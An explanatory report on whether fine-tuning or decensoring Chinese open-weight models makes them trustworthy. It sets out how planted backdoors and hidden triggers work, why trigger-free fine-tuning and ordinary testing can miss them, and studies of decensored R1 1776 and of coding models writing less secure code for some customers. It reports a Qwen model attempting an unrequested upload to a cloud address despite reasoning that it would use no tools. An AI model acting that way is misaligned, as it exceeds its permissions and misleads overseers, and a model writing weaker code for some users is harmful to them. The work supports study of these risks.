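# Whether fine-tuning or decensoring a foreign base model makes it trustworthy

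## Re-tuned models, hidden triggers and what trust would require

Fine-tuning is the further training of an AI model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Decensoring is changing a model so that it answers questions it used to refuse or meet with an official line. Western companies often fine-tune language models that Chinese developers have released for anyone to download, such as DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi, and release the results under their own names. Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to remove its censorship and released it as R1 1776. Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, fine-tuned a Kimi model and released it as Composer 2. Whether fine-tuning or decensoring makes a model trustworthy depends a good deal on what "trustworthy" means.

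### From download to product

A language model's behavior depends on billions of numbers called weights. The organization that trains the model, the supplier, first has it predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce its errors. In post-training, the supplier then shows the model examples of good answers, or rewards outputs that score well so that similar ones become more likely. The finished weights are stored in large files. Some suppliers keep these files and sell access to the model through an app or an online interface. Others publish them, which makes the model open-weight. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) defines open-weight models as those whose weights are free to download, use and modify, and adds that suppliers seldom share the training data and code as well. People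 who download the weights therefore get very little information about how the model was trained.

A company that builds on such a model, called a downstream developer, copies the files to its own or rented machines, prepares examples of the behavior it wants, trains the model on them and gives the new weights a new name. The licenses mostly permit this. Alibaba released Qwen3 under the Apache 2.0 license and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license, and both licenses allow modification and resale. In September 2025, derivatives of Chinese models made up 63% of new fine-tuned or derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model files, according to Meinhardt and colleagues.

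Here, "base model" means the model a developer starts from, however much training its supplier has already given it. Researchers often reserve the term for a model that has had only its first round of training and has not yet been taught to chat. In the broader sense used here, DeepSeek-R1 is the base model of R1 1776, even though it had already been trained to reason at length before Perplexity fine-tuned it.

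A re-tuned model's files need not identify the model it was built from. Townsend (2026), in *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?*, reported research showing that a country-of-origin label can obscure what a model descends from and what behavior it has inherited. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, makes the same point by contrasting a Huawei radio, which a government can find on a tower and take down, with a model, which can pass through several products under several names. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that open-weight models often go through many rounds of modification and redistribution across several jurisdictions, which makes it easier for a single participant to introduce harmful behavior and harder to work out afterwards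 who was responsible.

A company that runs the weights on its own machines largely avoids the common worry about sending its data to China, as it would if it used the supplier's app. Weights are numbers and cannot open network connections by themselves. They can cause harm only through the model's output, when someone believes a false answer, someone installs insecure code, or the surrounding software carries out a command. The risk from commands has grown as companies have turned models into agents, which read files and run commands with little supervision.

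### Four claims in one word

People who call a re-tuned model trustworthy may mean that it answers freely, for example by giving an account of the Tiananmen Square killings when asked. They may mean that it performs well, writing code that runs and doing arithmetic correctly. They may mean that it has no hidden behavior that some unknown word or circumstance would trigger. Or they may mean that somebody who is able to check the model is accountable when it goes wrong.

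Whether a model answers freely and performs well is fairly easy to test, because the tester can write the questions and read the replies. Showing that it has no hidden behavior is harder, because the claim covers every possible input and the tester does not know which inputs matter. No test of a model can establish accountability, which depends on contracts, law and access to information. Under the MIT and Apache licenses, the supplier gives no warranty. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote in War on the Rocks in April 2026 that the current situation, in which nobody bears responsibility for harm from hosting or publishing open-weight models, is untenable.

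Any one of these claims can be true while another is false. A developer can remove all censorship from a model without learning whether it has hidden triggers, and a model that still recites the official line on Taiwan may have none. A company can promise to pay for any damage its product does without knowing whether a trigger exists. Most of the confusion about re-tuned models comes from treating evidence for one of these claims, usually uncensored answers, as evidence that the model has no hidden behavior.

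### A backdoor as two functions

A backdoor is behavior that someone has deliberately planted in a model and that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a topic or a circumstance such as a date. Write x for the input and f(x) for what the model produces. Then a model with a backdoor looks like this:

f(x) = g(x) when x does not contain the trigger

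f(x) = h(x) when x contains the trigger

Suppose a bank's programmers use a model to write code, and the trigger is the name of one payments library. On ordinary requests, the model computes g and writes good code. When a request names the library, it computes h and writes code that looks just as good but skips the check that the user has logged in.

The notation describes a model's behavior, not anyone's intent. A model can treat two kinds of input differently without anyone having planned it, because training data contain many accidental associations. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reported that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for a US organization than for a Chinese one. That difference fits the pattern of g and h, but calling it a backdoor would also require showing that somebody put it there deliberately.

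Two rates describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the planted behavior appears. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it appears. Suppose a tester who knows about the payments library writes 200 requests that name it, and 184 of the replies omit the login check. The attack success rate is 184/200, or 92%. The tester then writes 1,000 requests that do not name the library, and 3 of the replies omit the check, so the false trigger rate is 0.3%. To see whether the backdoor persists through fine-tuning, the tester runs the same requests on the retrained model. If the attack success rate is still near 90%, the backdoor has survived. If it has fallen to 0.3%, naming the library no longer makes a difference, at least for this trigger.

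A backdoor's measured success rate also depends on how testers count. *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes a study in which researchers drew 32 replies to each triggering prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any reply contained the planted command. By that rule, a backdoor that fires on 8% of single runs scores 1 − 0.92^32, or about 93%. Both figures are correct, but confusing them misstates the rate by a factor of more than ten. An attacker who can keep trying will care about the 93%, while a company estimating the damage from one request will care about the 8%.

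The downstream developer does not know the trigger, so it cannot compute the attack success rate. Its ordinary tests measure how the model behaves on ordinary inputs. If there is a backdoor, these tests give some indication of the false trigger rate, but a low rate is little reassurance because a well-made backdoor also has one.

Random testing can easily miss a rare trigger. Suppose the payments library comes up in one request out of a million. A test of 10,000 random requests would have about a 1% chance of including it, but a product that handles 100,000 requests a day would encounter it about once every ten days. An attacker could make that happen sooner by putting the trigger in a document or web page that the model is likely to read.

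### What trigger-free training can reach

Fine-tuning is a search for weights that fit the developer's examples. Write θ for the weights. Each example pairs an input x with a desired output y, and training adjusts θ to reduce

L(θ) = the average, over all the examples, of the error between f(x; θ) and y.

If no example contains the trigger, then f(x; θ) equals g(x; θ) in every term of that average, and h does not enter the formula. Two sets of weights that agree on every ordinary input therefore get the same score, even if one omits the login check when the trigger appears and the other does not. Nothing in the training favors the harmless one. Trigger-free examples directly constrain only g, no matter how many are added.

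Improving g may also change h, because both describe what the same set of weights does. Every adjustment made to improve g shifts weights that h may also depend on. Neural networks are prone to losing old skills as they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and a planted behavior is as vulnerable to this as any other. Improving g may therefore overwrite h, weaken it, or leave it unchanged.

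Fine-tuning could plausibly overwrite a backdoor, but the evidence for this is indirect. Casper and colleagues point to studies in which even benign fine-tuning, with no harmful examples, brought out harmful behavior that the supplier had trained the model to avoid. Such training might also weaken a supplier's backdoors by accident. However, refusing harmful requests is a broad habit that applies to many inputs, some of them close to what the developer trains on, whereas a backdoor can depend on one rare string, far from anything in the developer's examples. A supplier that expects customers to fine-tune can choose the string with that in mind. Fine-tuning may also change the model very little, either because the base model already does the job well and makes only small errors to correct, or because the developer uses one of the popular methods that freeze the original weights and train only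 a small add-on. Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor from a given model has to be determined by experiment.

The same picture explains why decensoring works so visibly. Censorship also has triggers, the topics on which the model refuses or recites, but everybody knows roughly what they are. A developer can write a thousand questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Taiwan, attach honest answers and train on those. Because the examples contain the triggers, the training acts on h directly. Training can reduce refusals of dangerous requests for the same reason. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), an account of the House investigation, gives an estimated cost of $4,400 for reducing the refusal rate of a new model from the Chinese developer Zhipu from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. These results show that a developer can change conditional behavior once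 it knows the condition, but with a hidden trigger the developer doesn't know the condition.

### What is publicly known about planted backdoors

US officials fear that Chinese models contain hidden backdoors that could leak users' information. In July 2026, Albergotti wrote in Semafor that no solid evidence had ever confirmed this fear (*Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, 2026). A week later, Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026) summarized reporting by Viola Zhou of Rest of World that nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model. The security company HiddenLayer forensically examined DeepSeek-R1 and found no evidence of country-specific backdoors, according to Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?*

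On October 26, the AI company Cohere published an incident involving Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next model. Wes (2026) reports in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that someone had asked the model to write a detection rule. Instead, it tried to upload a test string to a storage address on Alibaba's cloud, although it had written in its visible reasoning that it would use no tools. Cohere's sandbox, the sealed environment where the model was running, blocked the connection, and there is no sign that any data got out. Three days later, the security company Check Point published a follow-up in which the upload destinations varied.

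This unrequested behavior is worrying, and a company about to give the model access to its network should take it seriously. But it is weak evidence of a backdoor. A backdoor planted to steal data would more likely send it to an address the thief controls, so the varying destinations count against that explanation, though they do not rule it out. The case would be stronger if someone identified a trigger, showed that uploads are frequent when it is present and rare when it is absent, and then gave some reason to think the pattern was deliberate. As of mid-November, Wes still described the backdoor as a hypothesis.

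The House committees' report followed on November 20. Its fifth finding is that the behavior and security properties of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Bot Mutiny, whose writer had read roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages, lists two kinds of support for the finding that risks are growing: research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts touched on politically sensitive topics, and an assessment of how well Zhipu's model can build cyberattacks. Neither demonstrates a planted trigger. The report also has a classified annex, so the government may know more than the public does.

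As of early December 2026, then, the public evidence contains suspicious behavior and no established backdoor. How much comfort to take from that depends on how good the searching has been. Let p be the probability one gave to a backdoor before anyone looked, and d the probability that the search would have found it if it were there. If the search comes up empty, the probability becomes

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

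If a model has, for illustration, a 5% chance of containing a backdoor, a search that catches nine backdoors in ten and finds nothing lowers that chance to about 0.5%. A search that catches one in ten and finds nothing lowers it only to about 4.5%. Only the first deserves to be called a clean result, because the second adds little evidence that the model is safe. The two look the same to an outsider who knows only that someone searched and found nothing.

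For released Chinese models, d is mostly unknown, and it surely varies with the trigger. Ordinary users send these models a vast number of prompts, so a trigger that turns up in everyday use would probably have been found by now. Ordinary use is very unlikely to reveal a string that only its author knows. Tools that examine the weights themselves might do better, but they can't yet certify that a model is clean. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a scanner tested on 22 models gave none of them a "clean" verdict, though 17 were clean. Fedasiuk thinks developers can train the censorship out, but he wrote in War on the Rocks that no certification can guarantee that even a mid-sized model is free of backdoors.

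## Perplexity's R1 1776: removing censorship from DeepSeek-R1

Perplexity, a San Francisco company known for its AI search engine, released R1 1776 in February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1. The model is named for the year of the American Declaration of Independence. Its download page, *R1 1776*, describes it as a DeepSeek-R1 model post-trained to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship. The project's test results can be used to calculate how little a good score reveals about an unknown trigger.

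### What R1 did with sensitive questions

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, normally writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, but it tends to skip this step on sensitive questions about China. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored, after excluding any that one of three American models treated as harmful. R1 left its reasoning blank for all of them. In 97.3% of cases it gave a stock answer favorable to the Chinese government, such as that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times, and in the other 2.7% it refused to answer. A test that counted only refusals would therefore have missed nearly all of this censorship.

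Much of the information R1 withheld was still in the model. When Rager and Bau (2025), in *Auditing AI Bias*, started R1's reasoning with the words "I know this," the model described the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the use of military force and the large number of casualties. Naseh and colleagues inserted a phrase with which R1 often begins its reasoning, repeated it if necessary, and got full answers to 97.86% of their prompts without changing any weights. Perplexity therefore mostly had to change when R1 would use what it had already learned, rather than teach it modern Chinese history from scratch.

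### Building the training set

*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives the fullest account of how Perplexity did this. Human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity then built a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to recognize text about those topics in several languages. The company used it to find 40,000 prompts that the classifier marked as sensitive with high confidence, and discarded those containing personal information.

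The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* describes the 40,000 a little differently, as user prompts that had previously triggered censored answers. The difference matters somewhat in practice, because a classifier that selects by subject will also pick up questions that R1 would have answered properly, and R1 learns less from those.

Sherwood News' *Perplexity claims to have purged Chinese censorship and propaganda* quotes the company on "approximately 300 topics." The figure of 40,000 prompts appears in The Decoder, *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, and the paper by Naseh and colleagues. Perplexity's download page gives neither figure. If both figures are right, the average topic had about 130 prompts.

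Next, each prompt needed a good answer with a chain of reasoning in R1's usual style. The reasoning was probably worth including, because when Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on a data set that included a few censored answers with blank reasoning, the model began to skip its reasoning on unrelated science questions too. According to The Decoder, Perplexity found accurate, well-reasoned answers one of the hardest things to obtain and did not disclose where it got them. Outsiders therefore can't check the answers about Chinese politics that R1 1776 was trained on.

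Finally, Perplexity fine-tuned R1 on the pairs of prompts and answers using Nvidia's NeMo 2.0 software, eWeek reported. eWeek also described how the model responded, before and after this training, to a question about how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's stock price. The original R1 avoided any forecast and restated China's claim to the island. R1 1776 gave a financial analysis that included the possibility that China would retaliate with export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks.

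### What Perplexity measured and what it claimed

To check the result, Perplexity assembled a separate set of more than 1,000 examples on sensitive subjects in several languages. Human annotators and other language models judged how likely each model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitized reply. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* reports that the original R1 censored about 85% of the sensitive queries and R1 1776 censored none. It also reports rates of about 73% for DeepSeek's general-purpose model, V3, about 5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 1% for OpenAI's o3-mini and zero for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

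The fall from 85% to zero is far too large to be luck. The mix of human and machine judges is unknown, but the fall is also unlikely to be an artifact of judging, because the same procedure gave the original R1 a very high censorship score and GPT-4o a score of zero.

Perplexity also checked whether the training had damaged the model's other abilities. It compared R1 1776 with the original on four public benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), DROP (reading comprehension), MATH-500 (mathematics) and AIME 2024 (mathematics). The scores differed by a few tenths of a percentage point on the first three. On AIME 2024, R1 1776 got 79.8% and the original got 80.96%, a gap of about a third of one problem on a 30-problem test.

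Perplexity concluded from this that decensoring "had no impact on its core reasoning capabilities." That is reasonable for those four benchmarks, but a bit too broad. Microsoft later compared R1 1776 with its own decensored model and reported that Perplexity's version did significantly worse on a set of grade-school math problems in Chinese. A company that trains a model on multilingual political questions could easily miss such a loss if it checks only English scores.

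On the download page, Perplexity also makes the bolder claim that the model provides "unbiased, accurate, and factual information." Perplexity's main test did not measure this. The judges looked for evasion and censorship, and an answer can be free of both and still be wrong.

### Frank answers, not always correct ones

Naseh and colleagues ran all 10,030 of their prompts through Perplexity's online interface and found no censored answers, which strongly supports Perplexity's main result, at least in English. To compare the two models on accuracy, they then paired R1 1776's answers to 600 of the prompts with answers they had managed to get from the original R1. Two OpenAI models judged which answer in each pair was more factual. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1's answer in 58.17% of cases, and o3 chose it in 62.5%.

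If the two models were equally accurate and the judges had no other preferences, chance would almost never produce margins that wide over 600 comparisons. But the judges may well have had other preferences, such as for one style of answer. The margins also don't measure error rates, since R1 1776 could lose most of the comparisons while making only slightly more mistakes.

In one of its mistakes, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for constitutional democracy. GPT-4.1 judged both statements wrong, and judged that the original R1 had correctly traced his activism to the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s. Training on 40,000 confident answers about Chinese politics may have taught the model to answer such questions confidently even when it didn't know the facts. Nobody has shown that this is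 the cause, and it is hard to investigate because Perplexity has not disclosed the source of the training answers.

R1 1776 had other problems in Chinese. The China Media Project, a research group, tried Perplexity's free version in early 2025. In the group's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025), Alex Colville reported that R1 1776 handled most contentious topics with more nuance in English, but that its Chinese answers had hardly changed. When asked in Chinese about Taiwan, it called the island an inalienable part of China since ancient times. When asked in Chinese about human rights abuses in Xinjiang, it praised the Chinese government and accused foreign forces of making false accusations.

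This fits badly with a perfect score on a multilingual test. Perplexity might have used few Chinese examples, or its judges might have been lenient with them. Another explanation involves the copy of the model that Perplexity was serving at the time.

### Refusals that came back when the model was compressed

Perplexity's test, like any fixed list of questions, could find censorship only on subjects the testers had thought to include. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) developed a method that searches for the censored subjects themselves, a task they call refusal discovery.

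Their program starts by asking the model about "a sensitive topic" and writes the beginning of the reply itself, with words such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes." The model continues the list. The program keeps up to ten items, removes duplicates, and checks each new item separately, since a model might list a topic it would not refuse to discuss. The model writes six requests about the topic and then tries to answer them. If it refuses at least half, the program adds the topic to its list of refused topics. The program then picks a topic at random from that list and uses it to ask the model for more topics.

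Rager and colleagues first tested the program on Tulu 3, whose published training data includes the 36 kinds of request it learned to refuse. The program found 83% of them, only slightly more than the 77% found by asking Tulu 3 what it would refuse. The program helped much more with a DeepSeek model, because asking directly failed to bring out the political topics.

Rager and colleagues then applied the program to a smaller R1 1776, which has 70 billion weights compared with the full-size model's 671 billion. The smaller model is based on Meta's Llama 3.3, which DeepSeek had trained to reason like R1 and Perplexity had then decensored. The researchers tested it in two forms. The first stored each weight in 16 bits, as in the version Perplexity had evaluated. The second used quantization, a common form of compression, to round each weight to 8 bits, which roughly halves the memory a model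 needs and makes it cheaper to run.

The 8-bit model refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, none of which the 16-bit model refused. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit model reasoned about the question and described the protests, while the 8-bit model left its reasoning blank and returned an apology saying it could not answer.

The compressed model had apparently gone back to DeepSeek's behavior. The blank reasoning and the wording of the apology both matched what Naseh and colleagues had recorded from the original R1, whereas damage from rounding could have made the model clumsy or made it refuse all sorts of things at random.

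A likely explanation is that fine-tuning changed many weights only slightly. Suppose a weight was 0.4180 in DeepSeek's model and 0.4205 after Perplexity's training, and that compression rounds to the nearest hundredth. Both values become 0.42, so the change to that weight is lost. Other weights will have changed enough for a difference to remain after rounding. Whether the model answers or refuses then depends on the combined effect of the remaining changes.

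The problem also affected Perplexity's customers. Rager and colleagues saw similar censorship in the company's online interface, and a Perplexity engineer confirmed that it was running the compressed version, which was not the version Perplexity had evaluated. The company had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

The China Media Project published its test on March 4, so Colville may well have tested the compressed model. That would explain the unchanged Chinese answers without any fault in Perplexity's training data. It would not so easily explain why the English answers were better, since Rager and colleagues found the difference between the compressed and full-precision models in both languages. In June, Colville wrote in China Media Project's *DeepSeek's Democratic Deficit* (2025) that R1 1776 was still likely to repeat propaganda when asked in Chinese, but his example was the one from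 March. To settle the matter, someone would have to repeat the Chinese questions on the full-precision weights.

Two groups' findings about the 70-billion-weight model that Perplexity started from still conflict. Rager and colleagues found that DeepSeek's version refused a wide range of political topics. Naseh and colleagues ran their 10,030 prompts through DeepSeek's Llama-based model of the same size and counted only 0.15% of the answers as censored. The groups used different prompts and counting rules, which may explain the gap, though it is very large. The comparison between 16-bit and 8-bit weights is more reliable because it kept the same method and changed only the precision.

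Colville makes a further objection that would apply even to a perfectly decensored model. Chinese information control includes what the party calls public opinion guidance, the steady promotion of an official view on subjects that people are free to discuss. When the China Media Project asked R1 about natural disasters in China, for example, the model treated government figures as infallible and the official response as effective and humane. A list of 300 censored topics would probably not include floods and earthquakes, so neither the training nor the test would address this slant. The developer knows only some of the triggers even for political bias, where they are supposed to be common knowledge.

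### Microsoft's version

In April 2025 Microsoft released its own retrained version of R1. According to the model's download page, *MAI-DS-R1*, the company used about 350,000 multilingual examples on topics where R1 had shown bias, to try to stop it refusing to discuss them. It also used 110,000 examples from the training data for Tulu 3 to make the model better at declining harmful requests.

Microsoft tested MAI-DS-R1 on 3,300 prompts in 11 languages, all on topics that R1 had blocked. The model responded to 99.3% of them, the same share as R1 1776. (The page has "blocked 99.3%," evidently a slip for "unblocked.") MAI-DS-R1 scored higher than R1 1776 on Microsoft's measure of whether the answers addressed the question. In a separate Microsoft test with 320 harmful requests, it produced less harmful content than either R1 1776 or the original R1.

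According to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* listing on its Azure cloud service, DeepSeek-R1 itself generated the reasoning and answers in the training data. This is a sensible way to preserve a model's abilities, since the examples already resemble its own writing, but it would be a poor way to remove a backdoor. If one of Microsoft's prompts had happened to contain a hidden trigger, R1 would probably have produced the planted behavior, and unless somebody noticed, Microsoft would have trained the new model to repeat it.

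Microsoft warns on the download page that its version keeps the original model's limitations, "including security considerations."

### What the project achieved, and where the model is now

Perplexity set out to make R1 answer questions that DeepSeek had trained it to avoid, and at full precision it largely succeeded. Colville, one of the company's sharper critics, wrote that it had arguably done more than any other to retrain DeepSeek's model. Perplexity also published the weights under the permissive MIT license, so Rager and colleagues could run them at two levels of precision and trace the return of refusals to compression. If Perplexity had offered the model only through its website, outsiders would have seen some censored answers and had no good way to find out why.

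The project also showed how firmly a supplier's values are fixed in a model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), which uses R1 as a case study, concludes that R1's censorship is more than a surface layer over a neutral model but can still be changed. Other groups have removed it by finding and editing the weights most associated with it. On its download page, Perplexity claimed to have removed the censorship while keeping the model's reasoning intact, but it did not claim to have ruled out hidden triggers.

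In November 2025 the page showed 57,030 downloads over the previous month. It also listed 12 compressed versions of R1 1776 and 11 models that other people had fine-tuned from it. Given what happened with the 8-bit weights, Perplexity's score of zero can't be assumed to apply to any of them.

In November 2026, the model marketplace OpenRouter still had a page for the model, OpenRouter's *R1 1776*, but it listed no price and no company offering to run it. No provider there has served Microsoft's model since December 12, 2025, according to OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1*. Anyone who kept the files can still run either model.

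### What 1,000 clean answers say about a rare trigger

Perplexity's test found no censored answers in about 1,000 tries. That does not mean the true rate is zero. Suppose that R1 1776 censors a share r of prompts like those in the test. The chance that it gets through all 1,000 without a failure is

(1 − r)^1000.

If r is 0.3%, the chance of a clean result is about 5%. A higher rate would make a clean result even less likely, so statisticians would say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.3%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately the same limit. Naseh and colleagues got 10,030 clean answers, which lowers the limit to about 0.03% for prompts like theirs.

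The 0.3% limit from Perplexity's own test applies only to prompts like the ones Perplexity used. On Microsoft's 3,300 prompts, R1 1776 failed to respond about 0.7% of the time (roughly 23 prompts), which is more than twice that limit. If the true rate on Perplexity's prompts had been 0.7%, the model would have had less than one chance in a thousand of passing, so Microsoft must have asked harder questions or judged the answers by a different standard.

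Now suppose that DeepSeek-R1 had a backdoor, that Perplexity's training left it intact, and that its trigger turns up in one prompt out of a billion. The chance that 1,000 random prompts include it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.000000001)^1000,

or about one in a million. A model with this backdoor would therefore pass the test with a probability of at least 99.9999%. A model without it, and otherwise the same, would pass with a probability of 100%. Since the two are almost equally likely to pass, a pass gives almost no reason to favor one over the other. Someone who began with a 5% suspicion that there was a backdoor should end with a suspicion of 4.999995%.

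The same test is extremely good evidence about censorship, because censorship would have shown up in most of its questions. If the training had failed and R1 1776 still censored 85% of sensitive prompts, its chance of answering all 1,000 would be 0.15^1000, a decimal point followed by more than 800 zeros. But the test is nearly useless for detecting a behavior that shows up in none of its questions.

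More testing of the same kind doesn't help much. Perplexity's, Microsoft's and Naseh's prompts add up to about 14,300, which raises the chance of hitting the trigger to 14 in a million. For a 95% chance, a tester would need about three billion prompts.

Real tests aren't random, which can help the tester. Perplexity's prompts were all about sensitive subjects, so if a backdoor had a political trigger that came up in one out of every hundred such prompts, a set of 1,000 would almost certainly include it. But the judges would also have to recognize the planted behavior, and they were looking for evasive answers. Some Chinese models reportedly write less secure code when a prompt mentions a politically sensitive subject, and frank answers about Tiananmen Square would not reveal this. If the trigger had nothing to do with politics, such as the name of a payments library, the chance of it appearing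 in Perplexity's test would be even lower than one in a million.

By the same arithmetic, if a trigger occurs once in a billion prompts, the chance that any of the 40,000 training prompts contained it is about 1 in 25,000. If R1 had such a backdoor, its survival would have depended almost entirely on the side effects of training the model on other things. The compression result gives little reason to expect those side effects to remove it. Perplexity trained the 70-billion-weight model directly against the censorship, and enough of the old behavior still remained in the weights for rounding to bring it back.

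## Chinese coding models whose errors depend on who the code is for

Three companies have reported that Chinese models write less secure code for some customers than for others. CrowdStrike, a security company, found this pattern in DeepSeek-R1 in November 2025. Booz Allen Hamilton, a US government contractor, found it in newer Chinese models in June 2026. Hirundo, which modifies open-weight models for the companies that use them, found it in Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder in October 2026. No one has shown that a supplier planted the flaws. But the flaws pose much the same problem as a backdoor for a downstream developer, because the model does worse under a condition the developer may never have thought to test.

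### The same request from different customers

A coding model usually receives a system prompt, in which a developer describes the model's role, and a user's request. All three companies kept the request fixed and changed a few words of the system prompt. CrowdStrike, for example, told the model that it was a helpful assistant generating code for a cybersecurity company in Taiwan, then asked for something unrelated to Taiwan, such as code to process PayPal payments. Because a model's output varies from run to run, the researchers had to repeat each prompt and compare how often the code was flawed. A model that treated all customers alike would write flawed code at about the same rate for each.

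CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) combined 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of the system prompt and ran each combination five times, for 30,250 responses per model. CrowdStrike ran R1's weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the results. An AI judge scored each program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). On 85 programs that a person also scored, the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

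Booz Allen used nearly the same system prompt for *What's in America's Code?*, released on June 5, 2026. It tested four Chinese models (Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5, the starting point for Cursor's Composer 2) and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. The tests used eight tasks and 27 versions of the system prompt, including harmless ones that named a local restaurant or a football fan club. Booz Allen gives the number of trials as more than 2,800 in the main report and 3,389 in the technical appendix. The models refused so often that only 1,016 trials, or about 200 per model, could be scored for vulnerabilities.

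Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, describes a narrower experiment by Hirundo with a stricter measure of failure. Hirundo had a small version of Qwen3-Coder build the same web service, where users could sign up, log in and store a secret, for different customers. The model built 190 apps each for a US defense contractor, a Chinese defense contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group, and 380 for neutral customers. Hirundo then ran each app, attacked it with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark, and counted it as hackable if at least one attack worked. This leaves little room for a judge's opinion, whereas CrowdStrike's AI judge might have scored a program more harshly for mentioning Tibet.

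### How large the differences are

When CrowdStrike's prompts mentioned no customer or place, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. The rate rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. This is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

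In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 to write a complete web app for Uyghurs. The app worked, but it had no real login system, so anybody could open the administrator's page and see users' data. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. The apps R1 wrote for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

Hirundo's neutral and Chinese customers fared badly too. Antipov (2026), in *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?*, gives the rates for the original Qwen3-Coder and for the version that Hirundo modified to remove its political bias:

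| Comparison | Original model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Hackable apps: US contractor vs. Chinese contractor | 70% vs. 59% | 56% vs. 55% |
| Apps that leak secrets: Hong Kong group vs. neutral customer | 47% vs. 37% | 26% vs. 30% |
| Hackable apps when the prompt asks for secure code: US contractor vs. neutral customer | 74% vs. 59% | 49% vs. 48% |

The gaps in the original model are 11, 10 and 15 percentage points, which Luria reports as relative increases of 19%, 28% and 27%. The main flaw was that the app checked that a user had logged in, but not that the secret they asked for was their own. Uren (2026) points out in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* that a model that fails more than half the time even in the best case needs other safeguards anyway.

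Booz Allen reports much bigger numbers for Qwen3-Coder, whose vulnerability score was 130% higher when the prompt named a US federal agency as the customer than when it named no customer. MiniMax's score rose by 20% and DeepSeek's by 5%, Kimi's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%. These are relative changes in a score, so they can't be converted into percentage points.

The 130% doesn't necessarily conflict with Hirundo's 19%, because a score can keep rising as a program accumulates flaws, but a share that starts at 59% can rise by at most 69% in relative terms, to 100%.

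### How much could be luck

Researchers who compare many customers will find some differences by chance. CrowdStrike collected 250 responses for each version of the system prompt. If the baseline also had 250 responses, chance would produce a gap as large as the one for Tibet about 3% of the time. Comparing the 120 other versions with the baseline should therefore produce three or four such gaps even if the names had no effect. CrowdStrike calls several differences statistically significant but does not mention correcting for the number of comparisons.

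The pattern of the results is better evidence against luck. CrowdStrike singles out Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, but if the results were due to luck, the retailer or the carmaker on its list would have been just as likely to stand out.

Each of Hirundo's three gaps would arise by chance roughly 2% of the time. The experiment allowed 14 such comparisons: six pairs among four types of customer on each of two measures, plus two with the security instruction. One such gap could therefore easily be luck, but three are much harder to explain by chance, because they all point in the predicted direction and each comes from a separate set of apps.

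However, the three gaps may not be typical of the model's work. The anoni.net community (2026), in *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, notes that Hirundo chose this task because it had shown the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks. The other ten may well have smaller gaps or none. The choice didn't inflate Hirundo's figures for this task if the main experiment counted only new apps.

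Booz Allen's evidence is the hardest to assess, because the company published no margins of error and its 200 or so scored runs per model cover many customers and tasks. Luck is unlikely to explain a 130% increase, but it could easily explain DeepSeek's 5%. Booz Allen still counts DeepSeek when it says that three of the four Chinese models wrote worse code for the US government.

The rough agreement between the studies is more convincing than any of these calculations. CrowdStrike used an AI judge and Hirundo used working attacks, and both found worse code for customers that Beijing would dislike. Booz Allen and Hirundo both found a gap in Qwen3-Coder. The effect is probably real in at least some models, though nobody knows how common it is.

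### A planted backdoor or an unplanned flaw

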